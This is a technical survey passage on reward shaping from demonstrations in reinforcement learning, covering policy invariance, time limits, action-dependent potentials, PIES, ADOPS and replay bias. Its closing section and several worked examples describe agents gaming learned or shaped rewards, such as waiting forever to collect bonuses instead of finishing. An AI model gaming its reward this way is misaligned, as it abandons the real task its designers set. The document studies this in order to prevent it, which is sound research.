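In the corridor, this potential is 1 for going right in states 0 to 3, and 0 for waiting or going left. It contains information only about what the demonstrator did, not about how near the goal is. If it is used as starting values, the agent already goes right in the first episode. The starting value of 1 is too high in states 0 to 2, so learning has to lower it. Brys and colleagues could use the potential as starting values, a shaping reward or both. A potential that depends on the action complicates the guarantee about optimal policies.

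They compared their method with HAT (Human-Agent Transfer), which trains a decision tree to summarise the demonstrator's policy, then gives higher starting values to the actions the tree chooses. The first test was Cart Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The demonstrator was a nearly optimal learned agent that made 5% of its moves at random. With 128 recorded steps, the agent learned much faster with shaping than with reinforcement learning alone. HAT did worse, because 128 steps were too few to train a useful tree.

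Brys and colleagues then varied the length of the recording from 1 to 4,096 steps. Shaping needed far fewer steps than HAT to reach a nearly optimal policy, and two well-chosen steps can demonstrate this task well enough. With the longest recordings, however, both HAT and the decision tree alone beat shaping. The tree averaged out the demonstrator's random moves, while shaping gave each of them its own peak in the potential. More data from an inconsistent demonstrator can therefore make this potential worse.

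The second test was a version of Super Mario in which the agent collects points. Each demonstration was a single run by one of four demonstrators: a poor learned agent averaging 962 points, a simple hand-written program (1,250), a person (1,924) or a nearly optimal agent (2,619). For all four, shaping matched or beat the other methods in average score during learning and in final score. The person's play was too inconsistent for the decision tree to summarise, but it still helped the reinforcement learner.

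These results come from 100 trials per setting, with hand-picked parameters. But in Mario, Brys and colleagues used the potential only as starting values, because adding the shaping reward made it less effective. The Mario results are thus evidence for Wiewiora's alternative to shaping. They also provide little evidence about sparse success rewards, because Mario earns points along the way. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) builds on the construction to search for formulas that predict financial returns.

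### A reward inferred from the demonstrations

Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a potential that summarised several demonstrations instead of keeping each step separate. All four authors had also worked on the 2015 paper. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be good. Their version needs only the recorded states. It describes each state by features f₁ to fₙ, finds a weight for each, and uses the weighted sum as the potential:

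Φ(s) = w₁f₁(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

Using an inferred reward as a potential is unusual, because a reward describes the current step, while a potential should reflect future rewards. In the corridor, a perfectly inferred reward would be 1 in state 4 and 0 elsewhere. State 4 is final, so its potential has to be 0. Φ would then be 0 everywhere, and the shaping would have no effect. The method helps only if the inferred reward extends to earlier states along the route to the goal.

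A second version, called dynamic, avoids this difficulty. It trains a separate value function alongside the main one, with the negative of the inferred reward as its reward, and uses that function as the potential. Once that function has converged, the shaping reward equals the inferred reward.

The first experiment used a maze, with 25 trials per method. The reward was −1 for each step, −10 for hitting a wall and +10 for reaching the goal. One of the authors recorded ten imperfect demonstrations of 328 to 353 steps. The table below gives the number of episodes each method needed to beat the demonstrator's average, and the results from Mario, where the state had 27 variables and each method had ten trials.

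| Method | Maze: episodes to beat the demonstrator | Mario: episodes to beat the demonstrator | Mario: final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 110 | 11,000 | 1,410 |
| Inferred reward as potential | 90 | 10,000 | 1,432 |
| Dynamic version | 115 | 4,000 | 1,399 |
| Similarity (Brys and colleagues) | 136 | 12,000 | 1,268 |
| HAT | 135 | never | 867 |

The fastest method in the maze had the worst start, scoring −7,973 in its first episode, against −3,730 without demonstrations and −324 for the similarity method. The similarity method then deteriorated, and over 150 episodes it collected slightly less reward than the agent without demonstrations. Because the agent loses a point at every step, even a good starting policy loses value as the agent follows it, and the agent moves on to actions it has not tried. Müller and Kudenko's analysis of starting values would predict this kind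 of problem.

In Mario, the dynamic version reached the demonstrator's average of 1,224 points in about a third of the episodes that ordinary learning needed, but their final scores were close, as expected of a method that speeds up learning without changing the best policy. Lengthening each demonstration from 100 to 953 observations similarly increased the reward collected during training but did not significantly change the final score.

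The similarity method did much worse here than in the 2015 experiments. Suay and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the ten demonstrations, since the earlier tests used only one at a time. The two papers also describe Mario's state differently, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### Demonstration states as goals

Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023), in *D-Shape*, needed only one demonstration, and only its states. At each time step, the agent receives the demonstrator's next state as a goal g. The potential is the negative of the distance d to that goal:

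Φ(s, g) = −d(s, g)

The goal advances along the demonstration at each step, even if the agent waits. In the corridor, the agent starts in state 0 with state 1 as its goal, so the potential is −1. If it goes right, it reaches state 1 as the goal becomes state 2. The potential is still −1, and the reward for the step is 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1. If it waits, the goal is two states away, and the reward is 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8.

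The moving goal gives the agent a direction, which similarity to the demonstration alone does not. Wang and colleagues also tested Brys's potential without the actions, so that it measured only similarity to the nearest demonstrated state. In the corridor, that potential is 1 in every state from 0 to 3, so going right from state 0 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, the same as waiting. This potential therefore keeps the agent near the demonstrated path but does not move it forward.

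D-Shape also applies hindsight replay to the agent's own transitions, recalculating the shaping reward for each extra goal but leaving the task reward unchanged. This teaches the agent how to reach particular states even when it fails to follow the demonstrator.

Wang and colleagues tested D-Shape on empty grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 squares, where the agent lost 1 point per step until it reached the opposite corner. Across 30 training runs per setting, D-Shape learned faster than Q-learning alone, the modified similarity method and two other uses of the demonstration. Removing both the shaping and the extra goals left it no better than Q-learning. Removing only the extra goals hurt performance less, so shaping accounts for most of the gain.

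They also used demonstrations that ended in the wrong place, up to 6 squares from the goal on the smaller grids and 12 on the largest. D-Shape still converged to the best policy, though not always as quickly. Missing states in the demonstrations hardly affected it. For comparison, they added the negative distance to the demonstrated state to the reward, without taking differences. With a small weight, this reward also led to the best policy, but with a weight of 25 and a poor demonstration it did not, because the combined reward had a different best policy.

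These grids favour a potential based on distance because they have no obstacles, so the distance to a state on a good path is a reliable guide to progress. Distance is less reliable for a robot hand, which can be a centimetre from the right position with a wall in between. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that D-Shape helps only when its potential is helpful.

### Differences in predicted progress

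Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, replaced hand-written distances with a progress model, which estimates from observations what share of the task is done. Its input is the written instruction, an image of the start, five recent images and, if available, an image of the completed task. The output p is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = r_task + β[γp(t+1) − p(t)]

with β = 1 by default and a potential of 0 in final states.

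The basic training label for each state in a successful demonstration is the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed, so the label is 0.5 at the halfway point. In the corridor, this gives potentials of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for states 0 to 3, and the shaped rewards for going right are 0.225, 0.2, 0.175 and 0.25. These potentials differ from the true values, but going right still gives a higher shaped reward than any other action in every state.

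Clock labels treat every later moment in a successful demonstration as further along, so a model trained only on successes may rate a robot that has just dropped a cup as making progress. Nie and colleagues therefore used about 100,000 records of real robot attempts, including failures, and marked where progress stalled, fell back or recovered. The training loss penalizes the model unless its progress estimate after a drop is lower than its estimates before the drop and after the recovery, so nobody had to put a number on how much progress remained after the drop.

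On four long simulated tasks, success averaged over the course of training was 19.6% with progress models that used only clock labels. Adding the comparisons raised it to 36.7%. The comparisons did not work without the labels. A model trained further on the comparisons alone got more of them right, but its estimates covered a range of only 0.002, so the differences between them were too small to guide the agent.

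The main simulated test covered 40 tasks from LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation problems, with five training runs for each. After the same number of steps, agents trained on the sparse reward alone succeeded in 44.4% of attempts on average, while those that also received the shaping reward succeeded in 62.5%. Both kinds of agent learned corrections to an existing robot policy. Two other learned reward models did worse than the sparse reward alone on two of the four groups of tasks, so learned guidance can also slow learning.

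Nie and colleagues trained each method for 30 minutes on real robots. Shaping raised average success from 23.3% to 60.0% on three precise insertion tasks, and from 66.7% to 90.0% on three tasks of moving objects or pressing buttons. Each figure averages three training runs per task, with 20 test attempts per run. In a further trial with a plug, the shaped agent succeeded ten times in a row after 15 minutes and the unshaped one after about 45, but they trained only one agent of each kind. To adapt the progress model to a new task, they used five successful and five imperfect attempts, and marking the events in the imperfect ones took about a minute.

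Long tasks raise a problem that does not appear in the corridor. Müller and Kudenko show that a step forward still earns a negative shaping reward if it raises a positive potential by less than (1 − γ)/γ × Φ(s). With γ = 0.99 and half the task done, this threshold is about 0.005, which is roughly what one step adds to the potential in a 200-step task. Waiting is penalized more, so going forward remains the better choice. But an agent whose estimates start at zero receives a negative reward for a correct step and may turn to actions it has not tried.

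### Real transitions and stated guesses

Replay and shaping both raise the value of the states that a demonstration passes through. In replay, this value comes from recorded transitions, one of which contains the success reward, while in shaping it comes from an engineer's guess or a trained model's estimate about each state. With shaping, the agent still has to find the success reward itself. If the last step of a task is difficult, shaping can bring the agent close to the goal without showing it how to finish.

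The two approaches also raise different values. In the corridor, replay raised only the values for going right, while a potential that depends only on the state is equivalent to a higher starting value for all three actions. The agent then has to learn that waiting and going left are worse. Brys's potential also depends on the action, so it is closer to replay in this respect.

Shaping with a fixed potential has an advantage when the demonstration is misleading. In the locked-door example, the recording kept the value of going through the door at about 0.71. With the demonstration's return as Φ, an equivalent learner without shaping starts with a value of 1 in state 3. Its failures lower this value, and no recorded success raises it again. With continued exploration the error disappears, though this may take many episodes because the agent returns to the door until the values of the other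 states have fallen too.

A potential can also be built from demonstrations that lack the actions and rewards replay needs. D-Shape uses neither from its demonstrations. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) takes its demonstrations from video. Nie and colleagues first trained their progress model on roughly 20,000 hours of recordings, about 15,500 of which show people doing things with their own hands. Shaping also does not require an off-policy learner, and Wiewiora's equivalence extends to Sarsa, which is on-policy.

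Engineers can also combine the two methods. Nie and colleagues trained on their insertion tasks with SERL, whose learner normally replays demonstrations. The agent can then learn from the stored successes what earns the task reward, while the potential, based on progress estimates, guides it between successes. The potential does not have to come from a demonstration. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds one for sparse-reward tasks using a model trained on images and text, and keeps improving it while the agent learns.

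## Whether the best policy stays the same

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies because its rewards cancel almost completely over an episode. Suppose an episode visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and ends in s_T after T steps. The discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same is true of every state between the start and the end. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only two terms remain:

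γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero. If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, the factor γᵀ shrinks the term toward zero as T grows. In both cases shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

With the demonstration's return as Φ, shaping lowers the return of every policy that starts in state 0 of the corridor by 0.729. The demonstrator's return falls from 0.729 to 0. An agent that waits once at the start goes from 0.656 to −0.073, and one that never finishes goes from 0 to −0.729. The ranking of the policies and the differences between their returns stay the same. Policy invariance only requires that the optimal policies stay optimal, but this result covers mediocre policies too. A policy within 0.01 of the best shaped return is therefore also within 0.01 of the best success return.

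The argument holds for any bounded Φ, even a bad one. A potential built from a demonstration in which the demonstrator went the wrong way could slow the agent's learning, but finishing the task would still have the highest return.

An agent can sometimes collect shaping reward by going in circles or standing still, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If Φ is minus the number of steps left, state 3 has a potential of −1. Waiting there earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 in shaping reward at every step, for a discounted total of 1 if the agent waits forever. Finishing from state 3 earns 1 for success and 1 in shaping reward, so it beats waiting by 1, as it does without shaping.

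### The theorem and its converse

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of a discounted Markov decision process leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that, unless the engineer knows more about the particular task, any other change to the reward can lead the agent to a worse policy, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant. They traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to extra rewards that were not differences of potentials. In the standard example, from 1998, the rider of a simulated bicycle learned to circle and collect a reward for progress instead of reaching the goal.

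Some extra rewards that do not come from a potential still leave the best policy unchanged, although people sometimes misread the converse as ruling this out. Suppose the engineer adds a reward of 0.1 each time the agent goes right from state 2. No potential produces this reward, because the agent can earn it repeatedly by moving back and forth between states 2 and 3. From state 2, doing so forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.53, while finishing is worth 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, so the best policy is still to finish. If the reward for success were 0.4 instead of 1, finishing would be worth only 0.46, and the best policy would be to keep moving back and forth.

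*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in a given task. A bonus that isn't based on a potential may therefore be safe in a particular task, but the engineer has to know enough about the task to check, which isn't necessary with a potential-based bonus.

The factor γ in the formula has to be the learner's own discount factor. Suppose the engineer leaves it out, adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, and uses potentials three times the demonstration's return, which gives state 3 a potential of 3. Waiting in state 3 then gives a reward of 0, while finishing gives 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent never finishes. With γ included, each wait gives −0.3 and waiting forever gives a discounted total of −3, so finishing is better again.

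Wiewiora's result about starting values has a counterpart for policy-gradient methods. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) shows that shaping such a method is equivalent to using Φ as a baseline, a state-dependent number that the method subtracts from each return before adjusting the policy. A baseline affects only how noisy the updates are and leaves their average unchanged.

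### Time limits

Most training episodes have a time limit. An agent that runs out of time stops in a state that is not a final state of the task and usually has a nonzero potential. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) then stays in the sum, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to be when time runs out.

The same large potential is 2.187, 2.43, 2.7 and 3 in states 0 to 3, and 0 in state 4. If every episode stops after 10 steps, an agent that walks to state 3 and waits there gets 0.9¹⁰ × 3 − 2.187 = −1.14, while an agent that finishes gets 0.729 − 2.187 = −1.46. The shaped reward therefore favours an agent that never succeeds.

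Whether the best policy changes depends on the size of the potential. If Φ is the demonstration's return, waiting gives −0.38 and finishing gives 0, so finishing is still best. Under the ten-step limit, waiting beats finishing only if state 3 has a potential above about 2.09. A longer limit also helps preserve the best policy, because discounting shrinks the leftover term. With the larger potential, a limit of 14 steps is enough when γ = 0.9, but 113 steps are needed when γ = 0.99.

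Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit Grześ (2017) with a simple fix, setting the potential to 0 at the last step of every episode, whatever state the agent is in. The waiting agent's return then falls to −2.19, below −1.46. A state keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it earlier in the episode.

Another fix is to bootstrap at the step limit. The learner treats the end of the episode as an interruption and adds its own estimate of the reward the agent could still have earned. For example, the agent may be in state 3 on the last permitted step. The correct value of that state under the shaped reward is 1 − 3 = −2.

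| Treatment of the time limit | Value of going right | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 |
| Potential of 0 at the limit | −2 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Bootstrapping at the limit | −2 | −0.3 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.1 |

Both repairs make finishing the better choice, but they preserve different tasks. Setting the potential to 0 preserves the task with its time limit, where waiting on the last step turns success into failure and lowers the return by 1. Bootstrapping preserves the task without a limit, where waiting only delays success by one step and lowers the return by 0.1. Bootstrapping also depends on the learner's estimate for state 3, and while that estimate is still zero, the target for waiting remains −0.3.

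Canonaco and colleagues prove that, with a limit of H steps and a single goal, shaping preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within H steps. They conclude that engineers can ignore the leftover term in such tasks. But the theorem does not cover the policy that causes the problem, waiting in state 3, because that policy never reaches the goal.

They also give a condition that does protect the best policy:

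H > log_γ [ (V* − V**) / (Φ_max + R_max / (1 − γ)) ]

V* and V** are the returns of the best and second-best policies, and Φ_max and R_max are the largest potential and reward. In the corridor, a policy that always takes the same action in a given state never reaches the goal from state 0 if any of those actions is wrong, so V** is 0. The condition then requires at least 28 steps, which is safe but stricter than necessary, since 14 are enough.

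In their grid-world experiment, shaping without correction for the time limit learned better than a method by Cipollone and colleagues that avoids the bias by updating two learners, which takes twice the computation. The potential was the optimal value function of a simplified version of the task. Such a potential is probably on a similar scale to the true returns, and a potential on that scale causes no problem in the corridor either.

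### Potentials that depend on the action

Demonstrations contain actions, and a potential can use them. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the formula in 2003 to

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The sum still telescopes, but what remains is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. Every shaped action value is lower than the true one by that action's own potential.

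In state 3 of the corridor, going right is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.9. Suppose the engineer assigns a potential of 0.3 to going right, because the demonstrator did it, and 0 to waiting. Subtracting the potentials gives shaped values of 0.7 for going right and 0.9 for waiting. An agent that compares these values prefers to wait, so good advice has made the better action look worse. If the agent keeps waiting, no success reward arrives and its estimate for waiting falls until going right looks better again, so it cannot settle on either action.

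The agent therefore has to add the potential back whenever it chooses an action, which restores the values 1 and 0.9. If the potential depends only on the state, this doesn't affect the choice, because it raises every action's value equally.

This explains why two papers appear to conflict. Brys and colleagues, whose potential measures similarity to a demonstrated action, say that shaping with it preserves the order of policies. In *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020) say that potentials of this kind do not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Both claims are correct, but they concern different comparisons. If the first state and action are fixed, shaping lowers every policy's return by the same Φ(s, a), so the order of policies stays the same. But an agent choosing its next action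 compares returns that begin with different actions, and shaping lowers these by different amounts.

An engineer can avoid the problem by putting the potential in the starting values instead of the reward, as Brys and colleagues did in Mario. The table then holds estimates of the true values from the start, so the agent doesn't need to add the potential back.

### Potentials that change during training

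A potential may also change while the agent learns, for instance because a model behind it keeps improving. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the optimal policies stay the same if each step uses the version current when the agent leaves a state and the version current when it arrives in the next:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Φ for each state then comes from the same version when the agent arrives and when it leaves, so the terms still cancel. They stop cancelling if the learner always uses the newest version for both terms. Suppose Φ(3) rises from 1 to 2 while the agent is in state 3. The agent gained 1 on arrival and loses 2 on leaving, so the reward penalises it for visiting a state whose value under the model has just risen.

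Replay makes it harder to keep the best policy the same when the potential Φ changes, because the buffer holds transitions from many stages of training and the learner may recalculate their shaping rewards. Bahrpeyma shows that if the learner updates only the arrival term, the shaping terms no longer cancel. If it recalculates both terms with the current potential, each batch contains valid shaping rewards for a fixed potential, and the best policy doesn't change. But every revision of Φ shifts all the correct values, so the network has to keep relearning them.

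The 2012 theorem also guarantees less than it seems to when the potential Φ depends on the learner. If Φ follows a schedule fixed in advance, only the time has to be added to the state, but if Φ depends on the agent's current value estimates, the state has to include those estimates too. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for this enlarged process does not imply that the original task keeps its optimal policies.

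### An attempt to make any advice safe

Engineers often find it easier to reward particular actions than to design a potential. For example, they might give a reward of 1 for every step that matches the demonstration. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such reward into a potential. The learner trains a second value function, Φ(s, a), alongside the main one, using the engineer's reward with its sign reversed. Φ then serves as a potential that changes during training. Once Φ has converged, the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the engineer's reward on average.

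If the shaping reward equals the advice, the agent is training on success plus advice, and the converse of the 1999 theorem rules out a general guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The proposed proof assumed that the true and shaped values differ by the initial potential Φ₀, so starting Φ at zero seemed to leave nothing to correct. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that the values actually differ by the current potential, which depends on the action.

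Suppose the advice in the corridor gives a reward of 0.2 for each wait in state 3. For an agent that waits there forever, Φ converges to −0.2 / 0.1 = −2, and the shaping reward for each wait is 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2, as intended. Waiting is then worth 2 in the shaped task and finishing is worth 1, so the shaped task wrongly favors waiting. Adding the current potential back gives the correct values, 0 for waiting and 1 for finishing.

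Behboudian and colleagues tested this on a two-by-two grid. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and the advice gave a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. The agent learned with Sarsa, and each result is an average of 50 runs. The agent converged to the shortest route with the correction, but not with the original conversion, even when it explored more at the start.

However, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice when the advice rewarded moves towards the goal. Good advice makes Φ negative for the recommended actions, and Φ keeps falling during training. The agent adds back the latest value of Φ, which is lower than the values that shaped its earlier rewards, so the correction pushes it away from the actions it should be trying.

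Their own method, called policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice separately, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, only Q matters. In the corridor, a Q-learner with correct values and Φ = −2 for waiting in state 3 waits there as long as 0.9 + 2ξ is greater than 1. It starts to finish once ξ falls below 0.05, which happens in episode 49 when C = 50.

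With PIES, the agent found the shortest route on the small grid with both kinds of advice. Good advice also sped up learning with PIES on a 20-by-20 grid and a pole-balancing task. But Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice, using 5 for the harmful advice on the small grid and 50 for the helpful advice. Although the quality of the advice does not affect the final policy, it does affect the best choice of C, and an engineer may not know that quality beforehand.

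PIES comes close to leaving the objective unchanged in the strict sense, because it learns Q from task rewards alone and uses the advice only to influence which actions the agent tries. With Sarsa, the Q estimates still reflect the advised behaviour until ξ reaches zero, because Sarsa learns the value of the policy the agent is following.

### Bonuses that stay until the end

Reducing the advice to zero can hurt an agent that still needs it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that keeps the extra reward throughout training and changes it only where it would affect which actions are best. ADOPS uses separate critics for the task reward and the extra reward. If the task critic estimates that an action is worse than the current policy, ADOPS cuts the extra reward just enough to keep the action worse overall.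 If the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises the extra reward where necessary to keep it at least as good overall.

Suppose that in state 3 finishing is worth 1, waiting is worth 0.9, and the extra reward for waiting is 0.3. If its action values are correct, ADOPS reduces the bonus to slightly less than 0.1, so that waiting is worth slightly less than 1. It would leave a bonus of 0.05 unchanged, since waiting would then be worth only 0.95. A potential could not raise the value of waiting alone, because it shifts all of a state's action values equally. ADOPS therefore allows a wider range of extra rewards than potential-based methods, but it requires knowing the action values.

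The practical version uses the critics' estimates of the current policy's values. Forbes and colleagues prove that it preserves the optimal policies if these estimates are exact and the learning algorithm converges only to stable policies. Roughly, a policy is stable if changing its action in any single state would not make it clearly better. Neither condition is certain to hold for a neural network early in training, when the task critic may not yet have been trained on any reward. One variant therefore starts with the unmodified bonus and gradually introduces the correction.

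Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. The extra reward was a novelty bonus, which is larger in unfamiliar states, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about demonstrations. PIES did well at first, but its performance declined as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and it never recovered. Forbes and colleagues applied the decay to the bonus itself, which differs somewhat from the original PIES. All three variants of ADOPS beat PIES over 20 runs each. The variant with the phased-in correction also beat the plain novelty bonus (p = 0.038).

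An older method from the same group adds the bonus to the reward during the episode and subtracts it all at the end. The group ran each of the method's two versions once, and the agent never scored in either run. The subtraction has to make up for discounting, so with γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires subtracting about 23,000 at the end. Ordinary potential-based shaping avoids this because it accounts for discounting at every step, and the final subtraction is never larger than the potential of the last state.

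### Whether replay biases the policy

Demonstration replay leaves the reward unchanged, but Wu and colleagues argue that keeping demonstrations in the replay buffer permanently, as the methods of Hester and Vecerik do, can still pull the learned policy away from the best one. They say these methods assume that the demonstrations are optimal, an assumption that fails if the demonstrator was clumsy or wanted something else.

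Whether this is true depends on how the learner uses the recordings. Suppose the corridor demonstration contains a wait in state 0 and the learner uses tabular one-step Q-learning. The target for the wait is 0.656, which is the correct value of waiting, and replaying the wait a million times does not change it. The update uses the recording only as evidence of what the action leads to, not as a recommendation to take it, and a bad action is as informative in this respect as a good one.

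A demonstration that succeeded by luck, however, can make the agent prefer a worse policy. Add to the corridor a jump from state 0 that reaches state 4 half the time and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. Jumping is worth 0.5, less than the 0.729 for walking. Suppose the only recording is a successful jump and the learner draws half of every batch from it. Even if all of the agent's own transitions are jumps, the estimate for jumping is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the agent prefers jumping and fails half the time. This could easily happen in practice, because engineers tend to keep successful recordings and discard failures. If the learner instead drew uniformly from a growing buffer, the recording's share would shrink and the estimate would approach 0.5.

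Returns over several steps can also introduce a bias because they depend on the demonstrator's later actions. Suppose the demonstrator goes right from state 2, waits twice in state 3 and then finishes. The four-step return for going right from state 2 is 0.9³ = 0.729, but the action is worth 0.9, because a better agent would not wait. If another route from state 2 were worth 0.8, a learner that used the recorded return would wrongly choose it.

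The learner can avoid this bias by cutting the sum at the first recorded action that it would not choose itself. In the example, it stops before the first wait and uses its own estimate for state 3, which gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In a deterministic task, it can also treat the recorded return as a lower bound and take the larger of 0.729 and the one-step target. Mixing one-step and n-step targets reduces the bias but does not remove it.

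Neural networks add another source of bias, even with one-step targets. A network cannot fit every value exactly, so it fits best where it sees the most data. Suppose a network cannot distinguish two positions of a plug. Pushing is worth 1 in the position the demonstrator usually reached and 0.2 in the one the agent usually reaches, while realigning the plug first is worth 0.5 in both. If half of the samples come from each position, the network values pushing at 0.6, and the agent pushes. If the share of demonstrations shrank over time, the value would fall towards 0.2 and the agent would realign. The fixed share causes this bias by giving too much weight to situations the agent seldom meets, even though the demonstrator did nothing wrong.

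Wu and colleagues' criticism applies best to imitation losses, because these treat recorded actions as recommendations. A loss with a fixed weight keeps pushing the policy to copy any recorded detour, and if the weight declines instead, the engineer has to decide how fast. Imitation losses can also cause problems when two demonstrators act differently in the same state. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, a policy that can output only one action minimises a squared-distance loss by heading straight for the obstacle.

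Keeping demonstrations in the replay buffer does not by itself bias the learned policy. With one-step targets, the recorded outcomes must be representative of the task, but the actions don't have to be optimal. DQfD, the method of Hester and colleagues, does risk a biased policy, because it also uses ten-step returns and an imitation loss that never fades.

### What Wu and colleagues tested

Wu and colleagues' alternative is an action-dependent potential trained on demonstrated states and actions. One version uses a normalising flow, a model that assigns a probability density p to each state and action, and sets

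Φ(s, a) = c log(p(s, a) + ε)

where c sets the scale and the small constant ε prevents the logarithm from going to minus infinity. Another version uses the critic network of a generative adversarial network, which learns to score demonstrated data higher than generated data. Both extend Brys and colleagues' idea to states with many dimensions. The learner is TD3, and its actor maximises the shaped value plus the potential, so it does add Φ back.

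The policy is then unbiased, provided that the actor finds the best action and the learner estimates the shaped values well. These conditions matter because the learned value has to cancel the potential. For an action far from the demonstrations, Φ may be very low, so the shaped value has to be correspondingly high. If the agent has hardly tried the action, the network may not have learned this high value, and the sum of Φ and the shaped value will still favour the demonstrator's actions. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that a potential with sharp peaks around the recorded data can trap the learner in a poor local solution.

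The first tests of the method used nearly optimal demonstrations on two simulated robot tasks, inserting a peg and moving an object. The reward was 0 in the goal region and −1 elsewhere. Each episode had 40 steps, and there were five training runs. The version with the normalising flow learned both tasks, and the adversarial version succeeded in four of five runs. TD3 without demonstrations never found the goal, and behaviour cloning worked only from some starting positions.

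The test with poor demonstrations used a simpler peg task, restricted to a plane and with a fixed starting position. Some recordings lifted the peg much too high before inserting it. Others pushed it off course at points the best path must pass through, so imitation directly opposed the task reward. Both shaping methods still found the optimal policy. The main comparison was with TD3 plus a behaviour-cloning loss, tested at two values of λ, the weight on the task reward relative to imitation. With λ = 0.0001, it learned a worse policy. With λ = 0.01, it found the optimal policy according to the paper's text, but a figure caption calls the result suboptimal even after careful tuning. GAIL, which learns by imitation alone, failed with both good and bad demonstrations.

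This is evidence that an action-dependent potential can handle bad demonstrations better than a poorly weighted cloning loss. It does not show that replay is biased, because none of the methods it was compared with replayed demonstrations with the task reward. RLPD's success with inefficient maze recordings comes closer to testing whether replay is biased, though the experiments did not measure whether the final policies were optimal.

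Wu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to insert a peg, using one nearly optimal predefined path as the demonstration. The reward had an intermediate level of −0.5 for holding the peg above the hole, so it did not depend on success alone. The shaped agent found a good policy in about 200 episodes, while TD3 alone did not find the goal. Performance then dropped because the agent began to straighten the path to save time, and the peg hit the holder more often. The straighter path was an improvement on the demonstration according to the reward, and Wu and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for contact.

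## Learned dense rewards and reward hacking

Wu and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations and used its output as a potential. Many other methods train a model to score every step, then add that score directly to the success reward or use it alone. These learned dense rewards do not cancel over an episode as a potential's contributions do. The agent may therefore earn more reward by raising the model's score than by finishing the task, which is reward hacking.

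### Rewards from a discriminator

The best-known method of this kind is GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). GAIL trains a classifier, called the discriminator, on state-action pairs from the demonstrations and from the agent's own episodes. The discriminator outputs D(s, a), the estimated probability that a pair came from the demonstrator and not from the agent. The agent receives a reward such as log D(s, a), which is higher for pairs that look like the demonstrator's. As the agent's imitation improves, the discriminator trains on the new behaviour and learns to detect the remaining differences.

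An agent trained this way tries to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, a discounted count of how often each state and action occur together:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

In the corridor, the demonstration gives ρ = 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 for going right in states 0 to 3, and 0 for every other state-action pair. An agent whose ρ has the same values walks straight to the goal.

But suppose the demonstrator waits once in state 0 before walking. Waiting in state 0 now has a ρ of 1, and going right from it has a ρ of 0.9. A policy that depends only on the current state matches these values by waiting in state 0 with probability 1/1.9, or about 53%. Its expected return is 0.656, the same as the demonstrator's, although it would get 0.729 if it never waited. Like SQIL, GAIL keeps success as the objective only in the weak sense.

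POfD adds the task reward back, so the agent has a reason to improve on the demonstrator. The result depends on the relative size of the two rewards. Suppose the discriminator stops learning and gives a bonus b for each pair in the demonstration above, including the wait. An agent that waits in state 0 forever gets 10b, and one that finishes without waiting gets 3.439b + 0.729. Waiting forever is therefore better if b is larger than 0.111.

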